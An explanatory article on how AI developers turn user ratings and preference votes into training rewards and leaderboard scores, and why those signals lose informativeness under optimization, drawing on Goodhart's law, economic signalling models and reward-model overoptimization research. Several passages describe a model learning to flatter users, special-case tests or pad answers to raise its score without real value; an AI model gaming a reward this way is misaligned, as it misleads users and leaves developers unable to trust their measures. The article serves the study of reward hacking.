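# Why User Feedback Becomes Less Informative When AI Assistants Are Trained on It

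## How user ratings become training data

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on a very large amount of existing writing. After this first stage, a model can continue a passage, and its developer trains it further to give answers that people find useful. Because nobody has a formula for a useful answer, companies record how people respond to answers and use these records, called feedback signals, to train and rank models.

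Companies use feedback as a proxy for an answer's value to the person who asked, which they cannot observe directly. Economists have long had reason to expect a proxy to become less reliable once decisions depend on it, because everyone with a stake in the result can adjust to it. For AI assistants, that includes the models themselves, users, paid raters and the companies competing for high scores.

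### Four kinds of feedback

The most familiar signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and emoji reactions are similar. Ordinary users are not paid to give these ratings and seldom do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart. The ratings therefore come from the few users who felt strongly enough to leave one. Companies use them to train models and to test new ones.

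A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a rater preferred. Companies pay people to produce these pairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes crowd workers, engaged through data work platforms, whose tasks include "preference selection". Paid raters label every pair they are given, so the supply depends on the budget. Some pairs also come from users. Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, occasionally shows users two responses side by side and asks which is better, according to a copy of Google's documentation in Tech Dev Notes' *Feedback* (2026). Companies mainly use preference pairs to train the scoring models described below.

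Arena votes are similar, but they are used for a public leaderboard that ranks models from many companies. Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Because the site is designed for voting, it doesn't depend on users occasionally deciding to click a rating button.

User behaviour is the most plentiful signal, because every session produces some. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, gives the examples of asking for a new answer, closing the tab and writing an angry reply. For coding assistants, the obvious signal is whether a programmer keeps a suggested edit. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned host for software projects, announced in 2026 that it would train on the suggestions that individual users of its Copilot assistant accept or modify. Users provide this kind of data without extra effort,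 but it is hard to interpret. A closed tab may mean that the answer failed or that it solved the problem. GitHub's evidence that such data helps is a rise in acceptance rates, which are also a feedback signal and don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

### Which assistants train on user feedback

Among the large assistants, Gemini has the clearest terms. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying answers include feedback in the saved activity that Google uses for "training generative AI models". If a user has turned off activity saving but submits a rating, Google still receives the rating and the last 24 hours of chats, and may use them to develop its machine-learning technology. GitHub's terms are about as clear. Since 24 April 2026, it has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from individual Copilot plans for training unless the user opts out.

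OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to train models on user feedback. If a user gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback (*Is my data used for model training?*). These policies do not show that a particular model learned from ratings. The description of training data in Anthropic's system card lists web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, but not user feedback. The evidence is firmer for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company used thumbs data as a reward signal in one update.

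Meta's statement on training data includes people's interactions with its AI features and mentions labels such as "human ratings", but doesn't specify whose. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's privacy policy counts feedback given to its AI among the data it collects. Of these sources, only the paper by Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, shows that the company has trained a model on users' reactions.

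Less is documented about the remaining assistants. Microsoft trains on consumer Copilot conversations by default, and an older company notice, *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, gives thumbs ratings as an example of what its models can learn from. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover Grok, allow the company to use feedback "for any purpose whatsoever". That would permit training, but the terms do not disclose whether it happens. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Only Anthropic and Google stated that they train on user feedback. The policies of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did not specify, and Amazon's privacy policy did not address AI training at all.

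California now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these have added little information. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic name broad categories, such as user-provided data, but no specific datasets. Readers of these documents can usually learn whether a company may train on a rating, but almost never how much weight the rating gets. The documents do show that OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft all exclude business accounts from training by default, so the conversations they learn from come mainly from consumers.

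### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a message to a landlord and clicks thumbs-up on the result. Before any training, the company stores the click as a labelled example made up of the conversation so far, the answer, and a 1 for a positive reaction. In Han and colleagues' set-up, an answer that gets no reaction is labelled 0, so the many good answers that users didn't react to count as negatives. Positive reactions are so rare that the researchers oversampled them to make up 10% of the dataset's million examples.

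The company then trains a reward model, a second model whose only job is to predict the label. Han and colleagues took a small language model and replaced its text output with a single number, the probability $p$ that the answer earns a positive reaction. Training imposes a penalty of $-\ln p$ when the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is 0. If the reward model gave the landlord draft a 5% chance, the penalty is 3.0, and an adjustment that lifts the prediction to 10% cuts the penalty to 2.3. The same adjustment also lifts the score of other answers that resemble the draft, including those that share nothing with it except a warm closing line. (Because positives are about a hundred times as common in the dataset as in real traffic, $p$ is useful for ranking answers and overstates how often users will click.)

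Reinforcement learning is the step that changes the assistant. The assistant answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Meta's experiments, the assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, over roughly 10,000 rounds. No user needs to read any of these answers. By this point the thumbs-up has become part of a general rule about what people like, which applies to prompts that the landlord's tenant never wrote.

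Developers rarely train a model on predicted ratings alone. OpenAI describes combining reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for predicted heart reactions.

Developers also restrain the process, because a reward model's score is a proxy that, in Lambert's account, is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Training then seeks the model $\pi$ that maximises

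$$E_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for answers that the new model writes, the average logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets the price of change.

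This objective has an exact solution, which shows the effect of the penalty. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose one in fifty drafts from the starting model ends with a warm closing line, and such a line adds 0.3 to the score while nothing else affects it. With $\beta = 0.3$, the odds of a warm ending rise by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, and about one draft in twenty has one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$, and nearly three in ten drafts have one. The penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, regardless of whether the change helps users.

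### Choosing which model to release

A company can use ratings to help choose which model to release without training on them. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This A/B test does not alter the candidate, but people weigh its results alongside safety evaluations and expert testers' impressions when deciding whether to launch the model.

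The two uses differ mainly in how strongly they optimize for ratings. Reinforcement learning searches through an enormous number of possible answers for ones that score well, whereas a launch decision picks from a handful of finished models. Repeated launch decisions narrow this difference somewhat. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year, and a company that keeps whichever version users rate higher selects for ratings each time. The same reward model can also be used for both training and launch decisions. Han and colleagues recommend checking its score before release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to stop any version that users would like less.

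### Turning pairwise choices into scores

A thumbs-up concerns a single answer. Preference pairs and arena votes compare two, and the standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer, or each assistant, a score $s$ and takes the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to be

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Training a reward model on preference pairs means finding the answer scores that make raters' actual choices most likely. If the model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4, it predicts that a rater will choose the first 69% of the time. The training penalty is 0.37 if the rater chooses the first and 1.17 if the rater chooses the second.

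Leaderboards usually stretch the same formula onto a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A model with a 24-point lead has a winning probability of $1/(1+10^{-0.06})$, or about 53%. It would win about 534 of a thousand votes against the other model, compared with 500 if the two were equal. A thousand votes is too few to measure this lead well, because the margin of error would be about 22 points either way. With a hundred thousand votes, the margin shrinks to about two points.

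Both formulas depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score on a leaderboard would not change any predicted result. An arena score therefore places a model relative to the others and does not show whether the models as a group are getting better or worse for users.

### What makes a signal informative

Informativeness is how well a signal predicts the real value of an answer to the user. One convenient measure is the squared correlation between the signal $S$ and the value $V$:

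$$\rho^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,V)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(S)\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$$

The squared correlation between the signal and the value $V$ runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the variation in $V$ that the best straight-line prediction from the signal accounts for. In practice, researchers need a stand-in for $V$, such as an expert's audit or a test of whether the code runs, and any estimate is only as good as that stand-in. The measure also depends on the mix of answers. When all the answers are about equally good, there is little variation to predict, so the figure will be lower even if the raters are just as careful.

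A rating can go wrong in four ways, which call for different remedies. The table uses four invented answers, A to D, whose real values on a ten-point scale are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each row after the first introduces one fault.

| Ratings given | A (value 2) | B (value 4) | C (value 6) | D (value 8) | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.56 |
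| Constant bias | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Drift | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Exploitation | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.40 |

Random noise comes from moods, misclicks and hasty reading, which in this example push each rating two points up or down. This noise averages out with more data. If four raters with independent errors of this size scored each answer, their average rating would have an informativeness of about 0.83.

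A constant bias makes every rating too high by the same amount. If that amount is one point, the average is 6 when it should be 5. This misleads a company that wants to know how good its answers are, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two answers. But a preference for long answers or for agreement raises some ratings more than others, so it makes ratings less informative even before anyone exploits it.

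Drift is a change over time in what a given rating means. Suppose users rated answers A and B in January and C and D in June, and by June they had grown used to better assistants and rated everything three points lower. The gaps between ratings within each month are still correct, but the order across months is wrong, because C is rated below B although it is the better answer. This happens without anyone manipulating the ratings, and collecting more ratings in the same two months would not fix it.

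In the last row, a model in training has learned to flatter users and does so in answer A. The rating rises from 2 to 6 while the value stays at 2. This is exploitation, which means raising the signal without raising the value it is meant to measure. Adding a thousand raters who all enjoy flattery would not correct the error, because they would also give the answer a 6. Training on ratings causes this loss of information, since the model learned to flatter only because high ratings were rewarded. Misclicks and shifting standards, by contrast, would persist even if the company stopped training on ratings.

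A fall in informativeness does not alone show whether drift or exploitation caused it. Asking users in June to rate January's answers again helps distinguish the two, because drift changes the rating of the same answer. A flattering answer that users rated 6 in January will get a 6 again in June unless they have tired of flattery, in which case the data contain both drift and exploitation.

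## Why a signal weakens when decisions depend on it

Central banks ran into this problem with the money supply in the 1970s. Many had begun to set targets for some measure of money, as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each picked the measure that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The oil shock and a boom and bust in property could explain part of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets, as he recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018).

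### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), Goodhart first stated as a law that any observed statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the line half as a joke and had only limited observations to support it. Many people now know the law in Marilyn Strathern's more absolute wording from 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's wording is a better guide to user feedback because it concerns the relationship between two quantities, and informativeness is a relationship of that kind. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the relationships are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A correlation between thumbs-up clicks and good answers could likewise be real in data from before any company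 trained on clicks.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Both happened in an experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores became useless as a measure of learning, and pupils spent lesson time memorising answers to one test.

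Robert Lucas, an American macroeconomist, explained why such relationships shift. A model fitted to past data estimates how people behaved under past policies. People respond to policy, so a new policy changes their behaviour and therefore the numbers in the model. Suppose sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake general inflation for demand for their own goods. As long as average inflation stays steady, high inflation will coincide with high output. But if a government permanently raises inflation to increase output, sellers will come to expect the higher rate and output will return to its trend.

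Under the Lucas critique, economists still have some hope of forecasting how people will respond to a policy if the government adopts a fixed rule that everyone understands. Working out how much weight a signal should get starts from that possibility.

Goodhart thinks the law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is more general because it also covers the behaviour of the authorities who set a target. They want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by others. A company that has publicly promised rising user satisfaction has the same temptation.

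### When effort leaves the signal intact

Adaptation does not always destroy information. The standard counterexample is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal to employers. Suppose workers differ only in quality $q$, which employers cannot see, and that a qualification of level $x$ costs a worker $x^2/(2q)$ in effort. Better workers therefore find any given level cheaper. If employers pay a wage equal to $x$, each worker chooses the level that maximises

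$$x-\frac{x^2}{2q}$$

and the best choice is $x=q$. A worker of quality 1 earns a level-1 qualification and a worker of quality 4 earns a level-4 one. Employers can read quality straight off the certificate, and the wages they offered turn out to be correct. The weaker worker could imitate the stronger one, but would spend 8 to get a wage of 4.

Everyone in this example works for the certificate, and nobody becomes more productive. The worker of quality 4 earns a wage of 4 and spends 2 of it on the signal. Frankel and Kartik's *How Wasteful is Signaling?* gives a formula for the wasted share, $B/(B+S)$, which holds when the relevant elasticities are constant. $B$ is the percentage rise in the reward when perceived quality rises by 1%, and $S$ is the percentage growth in a worker's cost advantage when true quality rises by 1%. Both equal 1 in the example, so half the wage is wasted, although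 the certificate's informativeness is still 1.

Spence's model shows that people can put effort into raising a signal without making it less informative. The signal becomes less informative only if something breaks the link between how good people are and how far they raise it.

### A model of gaming ability

In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik break that link by letting people differ in both their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the signal above that level. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021), they ask how a decision-maker should use such a signal.

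Consider a search engine that ranks websites. Each site has a true relevance $\eta$, which is also the score it would have if its owner did nothing to influence the ranking. The search engine sees only the actual score $x$ and assigns a ranking

$$y=\beta x+\beta_0$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the signal. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the price of change in reinforcement learning.) An owner who inflates the score by an amount $b$ gains $\beta b$ in the ranking and pays a cost of $b^2/(2m\gamma)$. Here $\gamma$ is the owner's gaming ability and $m$ stands for the stakes, or for how easy the signal is to manipulate in general. The next bit of inflation is worth $\beta$ and costs $b/(m\gamma)$, so the owner stops at $b=m\beta\gamma$. The search engine therefore observes

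$$x=\eta+m\beta\gamma$$

Gaming does damage because $\gamma$ differs between owners. If every owner had the same $\gamma$, gaming would only add a constant bias, as when marketplace ratings rise equally for every seller. Suppose $m=1$, and one site has a relevance of 6 and an owner who does no gaming, while another has a relevance of 5 and an owner with a gaming ability of 2. At a weight of 1 their scores are 6 and 7, so the less relevant site ranks first. At a weight of 0.4 their scores are 6 and 5.8, so the more relevant site ranks first.

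How much information survives depends on how widely quality and gaming ability vary. When the two are uncorrelated, the squared correlation between the score and real quality is

$$\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\eta^2+m^2\beta^2\sigma_\gamma^2}$$

with $\sigma_\eta^2$ and $\sigma_\gamma^2$ the two variances. Setting $m$ and both variances to 1 reduces this to $1/(1+\beta^2)$. A signal with no weight on it is perfectly informative, and informativeness falls steadily as the weight rises.

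### How much weight the signal should get

The search engine wants the ranking $y$ to be as close as possible to $\eta$, and Frankel and Kartik measure its loss by the average squared gap between them. Substituting the owner's response gives

$$y-\eta=-(1-\beta)\,\eta+m\beta^2\gamma+\beta_0$$

The constant $\beta_0$ can cancel the averages, so only the variation matters. With $m$ and the variances at 1 and no correlation, the loss is

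$$(1-\beta)^2+\beta^4$$

The $(1-\beta)^2$ term is the loss from ignoring real differences in quality. The $\beta^4$ term is the loss from rewarding gaming, and it grows quickly because a higher $\beta$ both induces more gaming and passes more of it through to the ranking.

The same total also divides usefully into the information that gaming has removed from the signal and the further loss from using the remaining information badly.

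| Weight $\beta$ | Squared correlation with quality | Loss from missing information | Loss from misusing the rest | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (signal ignored) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (optimum) | 0.74 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

The naive weight comes from data collected before anyone gamed the score. In those data the score equals quality exactly, so an analyst would recommend a weight of 1. Once owners start gaming the score, it loses half of its information, and trusting it completely is exactly as bad as ignoring it.

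Suppose the search engine then gathers new data and re-estimates the weight. In this example, the best weight for data that owners generated under a weight of $\beta$ is $1/(1+\beta^2)$, so a weight of 1 leads to a new weight of 0.5. Owners then game less, and the next three rounds give 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. The swings shrink until the weight settles at the fixed point, 0.68, where re-estimating gives the weight already in use.

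The weight at the fixed point is still too high, even though no analyst could improve on it with the data at hand. An analyst who treats the noise from gaming as given will choose the $\beta$ that solves $\beta^3+\beta=1$, but the $\beta$ that minimizes the loss solves $2\beta^3+\beta=1$. The factor of 2 appears because the weight itself creates the noise, an effect the analyst leaves out.

Frankel and Kartik also explain the gap by considering small changes to the weight. At the fixed point, the search engine makes the best possible use of the information it has, so a small change adds almost no loss by itself. But gaming has removed some information, and a slightly lower weight brings part of it back. In the example, cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.67 reduces the total loss by about 0.006. Each further cut helps less and does more harm, until the two effects balance at 0.59.

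The optimal weight is hard to maintain. When the search engine uses a weight of 0.59, owners game less and the scores become more informative, so an analyst using fresh data would recommend raising the weight to 0.74. That weight would make better use of the existing data, but adopting it would bring the gaming back. The better result therefore requires commitment, which means fixing the weight in advance and keeping to it even when a higher one looks better.

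Competition makes commitment harder. A bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that use them fully, so Frankel and Kartik treat the fixed point as a prediction of the outcome in a competitive market. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that gave user feedback less weight than its latest data supported while its rivals gave it full weight.

Higher stakes lower both weights. In the example, doubling $m$ to 2 lowers the fixed point to 0.50 and the optimum to 0.42, and raises the smallest achievable loss from 0.289 to 0.46. As long as quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the optimum is at most about 21% below the fixed point, however high the stakes.

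Sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, in which case gaming ability and quality would be negatively correlated. The optimal weight is still below every positive fixed point. If manipulation is mild, however, it can be above the naive weight of 1, because gaming by the weakest sellers narrows the spread of scores and the platform needs a larger weight to restore it. A safer summary of the theory is therefore that the platform should give the signal less weight than a fit to the data would, but not necessarily less than it did before anyone gamed the signal.

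The stakes also depend on who else sees the signal. Frankel and Kartik find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the original observers. A score that a company used only for its own decisions may become less useful to the company once customers and investors also follow it.

### What the model implies for assistants

This theory applies even if the assistant doesn't understand the rating system. Training takes the place of the website owner's choice, because it makes the assistant more likely to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

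| Symbol | Meaning in the theory | Counterpart for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ | Real quality | The value of an answer to the user |
| $x$ | Observed signal | The rating that the reward model predicts, or the users' actual ratings |
| $\beta$ | Weight on the signal | The share of ratings in the training reward or in the launch decision |
| $m$ | Stakes or ease of manipulation | How far training can move the model for a given reward |
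| $\gamma$ | Gaming ability | The room for raising the rating of a particular kind of answer without improving it |
| $y$ | Decision | The reward for an answer, or a model's place in the ranking |

In a simple case the match is exact. Suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt vary in how much they flatter the user, following a bell curve with variance $s^2$. Suppose too that flattery raises the predicted rating one for one and adds no value. Raising the average amount of flattery by $b$ earns a reward of $\beta b$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda b^2/(2s^2)$ for moving away from the starting model, where $\lambda$ is the price of change. Training stops paying off at

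$$b=\frac{\beta s^2}{\lambda}$$

which is the website owner's $m\beta\gamma$, with $1/\lambda$ as the stakes and $s^2$ as gaming ability. Halving the penalty doubles the flattery. Prompts differ in $s^2$, since a request for a sum leaves little room for compliments and a request for comments on a poem leaves plenty. These differences are what make the trained model's ratings less informative.

Frankel and Kartik's model fits less well in assuming that the decision-maker wants only to judge quality accurately. That describes a launch decision or a public ranking fairly well, but a company that trains on ratings also wants to improve the answers. Frankel and Kartik note that a designer who values higher output for its own sake will choose a higher weight than accuracy alone would justify, which may even be above the fixed point. A designer who cares about the effort that gaming takes will choose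 a lower weight. Both considerations apply to assistants, so 0.59 can't be treated as a recommended weight for any real training run.

In the theory, a signal that nobody acts on has a perfect informativeness of 1. But user ratings are noisy and biased before any company trains on them, so giving them no weight would at best restore their original informativeness, which may be well below 1.

In the model, gaming adds to $x$ and leaves $\eta$ unchanged, so it never makes an answer worse. When quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the correlation between $x$ and $\eta$ therefore shrinks towards zero without turning negative. But flattery that leads a user into a bad decision does reduce an answer's value. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe over-optimisation as using a metric to the point where further use is ineffective or harmful, and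 they distinguish several ways this can happen. Frankel and Kartik's formula covers the ineffective case better than the harmful one.

The smooth response $m\beta\gamma$ is another simplification. A website owner who knows the rule can calculate how much they would gain by gaming it, but reinforcement learning has to discover tricks by trial and error, and it can't reward a trick that never appears in the sampled answers. The response might therefore stay close to zero for a while and then jump. Researchers who study how people respond to algorithms have also begun to relax the assumption of full knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who do not fully know the decision rule, or who misjudge which of their actions affect which measurements.

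Finally, a thumbs-up is the highest rating a user can give, so a merely pleasant answer and an excellent one may both receive it. Frankel and Kartik show in a separate, simpler model that crowding at the top of a scale can lose information even if everyone has the same gaming ability, and that giving the signal less weight helps there too. For thumbs data, this crowding may matter as much as differences in $\gamma$.

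### When pursuing the signal improves quality

Frankel and Kartik assume that effort spent on the signal produces nothing useful, which is often too pessimistic. A student who wants a better grade can cheat or study. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a grading rule can make studying the better choice.

In the paper's classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. An hour of study raises both scores by 2 points. An hour of cheating on the test raises the test score by 3, and an hour of copying homework raises the homework score by 3. Cheating is the fastest way to raise either score alone, so students will cheat on the test if the teacher grades only the test.

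The teacher can nevertheless get the student to study by counting both scores. If each counts for half and the scores rise in a straight line with effort, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds only 1.5. Any weight on the test between one third and two thirds works. To replace an hour of study without lowering either score, the student would need to spend 40 minutes on each kind of cheating, or 80 minutes in total.

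In general, if a student can replace an hour of study with less than an hour of other activities and lose nothing on any score, no sensible grading rule can get the student to study. If an hour of cheating or copying were worth 5 points, the replacement would take only 48 minutes, and the teacher could not fix the problem by adjusting the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can produce the desired behaviour, then some weighted sum of the scores can too.

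This is a reason to combine user ratings with other measures, besides averaging out errors. Flattery may be the easiest way to raise a rating, and special-casing the tests may be the easiest way to pass a coding check, but a correct and clearly explained program could raise both scores. Training on both would then favour such a program over either trick, provided that the weights are reasonably balanced and the tricks are not too easy. Adding a second measure that the same trick raises, such as another user's rating, would not discourage the trick.

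Kleinberg and Raghavan are sceptical of keeping the rule secret, because people can learn about it from the decisions they observe. They are equally sceptical of a measure that no one can influence, because it would also remove the incentive to improve. Their result requires that the evaluator know how effort turns into scores. AI companies do not know this in any detail for the many kinds of answer an assistant gives, so they cannot simply calculate the right weights.

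A decision-maker may also value gaming ability itself. A college might reasonably want students who are good at preparing for tests, and a user might enjoy a charming assistant. Frankel and Kartik analyze a target that mixes $\eta$ and $\gamma$. With $m=1$ and no correlation, the usual advice reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the target, and the designer should weight the signal more heavily than the fixed point. Companies therefore have to decide whether charm is part of an answer's value or a way of faking it before they can estimate a good weight.

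### When manipulation adds information

Manipulation can make a signal more informative. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) analyses firms that post anonymous praise for their own products. This praise increases the information consumers get from the forum if firms with better products post more of it, and reduces that information if firms with worse products post more.

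For example, suppose honest reviews equal quality plus random error, and both have a variance of 1, so informativeness is 0.50. If each firm adds praise worth half its product's quality, each extra point of quality raises the average review by 1.5 points. The errors stay the same size, so informativeness rises to $2.25/3.25$, or 0.69. If firms instead add half a point less praise for each extra point of quality, good and bad products get more similar reviews, and informativeness falls to $0.25/1.25$, or 0.20.

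Which pattern occurs depends on whether firms with good or bad products gain more from an extra fake review. A firm with a good product may gain more because customers who try the product will come back, but a firm with a bad product may gain more because honest reviews are hurting it. Dellarocas's condition for the favourable pattern is that the net payoff from additional manipulation grows with quality.

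Even then, Dellarocas finds that in a broad class of cases, when honest reviews are precise enough, all the firms and society as a whole would be better off if manipulation were impossible. Firms still spend money on it because consumers assume they do, so a firm that abstained would look worse than it is. As in Spence's model, a signal can remain useful while people waste much effort on it.

For AI assistants, the favourable case would require the best answers or models to gain the most from rating-seeking behaviour. This is conceivable, since the same skill with language could produce both clearer explanations and more effective flattery. But this pattern would have to hold among the answers a company is trying to tell apart, and flattery is most useful to an assistant when it has no good answer to give.

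### Stock predictors after publication

Financial markets provide an unusually clean measurement of how a signal weakens once people act on it. Academic studies with known publication dates have identified many variables that predict which stocks will do well. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these variables and compared the returns of portfolios based on each one in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication.

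Returns were 26% lower in the middle period than in the original sample, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original sample would have earned about 0.74% in the middle period and 0.42% after publication.

The middle period makes it possible to separate the causes. Researchers search through many variables and publish those that performed well, and some of that performance is luck. The part due to luck, known as statistical overfitting, disappears in new data even if nobody trades on the finding. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline as an upper limit on this effect, because some investors may have learned of a predictor before publication. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it, which moved prices until part of the opportunity was gone.

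Two other findings fit the trading explanation. Predictors with higher returns in the original studies would have attracted more investors, and their returns fell more after publication. Returns were also higher for portfolios concentrated in stocks that are risky or hard to trade, where it costs investors more to remove a profit opportunity.

The exact split between statistical bias and trading is less certain. McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, estimated that returns fell by about 35% after publication. It attributed about 10 points of that to statistical bias, an estimate not distinguishable from zero, which leaves 25 points for trading. A later analysis on the website of the investment firm CFM, *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, examined which characteristics predict the fall in a strategy's return relative to its risk. The year of publication alone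 explained 30% of the differences between strategies, which is compatible with either cause, but the other important characteristics pointed to overfitting. Both causes seem to matter, and their shares depend on the sample and the method.

When investors trade on a stock predictor, they eliminate the profit it predicted, without faking the signal as a model does when it learns to flatter. This case supports Goodhart's general claim more directly than it supports Frankel and Kartik's account of gaming ability. It also shows why a drop in performance on new data is weak evidence of exploitation by itself, since luck in the original sample could have caused the drop.

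A company could use the three-period design to test a reward model. It would first measure how well the reward model's scores match expert audits on the answers used to build it, and then on new answers from the same assistant before any further training. A decline between those two measurements would reflect overfitting, because the assistant has not yet adapted. The company would then repeat the audit on answers from the trained assistant. Any further decline, after adjusting for changes in how much answer quality varies, would be due to training.

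## How training a model on ratings uses up their information

Training can make a reward model's scores less informative even if nothing in the system resembles cheating, because choosing the highest-scoring answer is enough to cause this. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the highest-scoring answers tend to be overrated.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

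The simplest way to optimise for a score is best-of-n selection. An assistant writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose each score $S$ is the answer's value $V$ plus an independent error $Z$, and value and error both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Informativeness is then 0.50 before any selection.

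Under these assumptions, an answer with a score of $s$ has an average value of

$$E[V\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This simplifies an equation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The fraction equals the informativeness before selection, so on average half of any high score is real value and half is error. The highest-scoring of ten drafts has an average score of 2.18 but an average value of 1.09.

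| Drafts per prompt | Average score of the chosen draft | Average value of the chosen draft | Informativeness among chosen drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.16 |

The last column compares the chosen drafts across many prompts. Their scores are all high and therefore differ little, but the part of their value that the score cannot predict varies as much as it did before selection. As a result, most of the remaining differences in quality are ones the reward model can't detect.

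Users still gain in this example because the average value rises with every extra draft, so a fall in informativeness doesn't prove that training has harmed anyone. But the company is worse informed, because the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two and no longer predicts well which of the assistant's current answers are good.

### When the score fails on unfamiliar answers

If errors follow a bell curve, value keeps rising with the score however hard a company optimises. Gao and colleagues note that this doesn't match their own measurements, in which value eventually fell. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

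Their example is answer length, which a few invented numbers can illustrate. Let $\ell$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose its value is $4\ell-\ell^2$, so that the ideal length is 200 words. The reward model was trained only on answers of up to 100 words. Over that range, value rises from 0 to 3, and the straight line $3\ell$ predicts it to within 0.25. An assistant trained to maximize this prediction will write longer and longer answers. At 200 words, the predicted value is 6 and the real value is 4. At 400 words, the prediction is 12 and the real value is 0. At 500 words, the real value is $-5$, which is worse than giving no answer.

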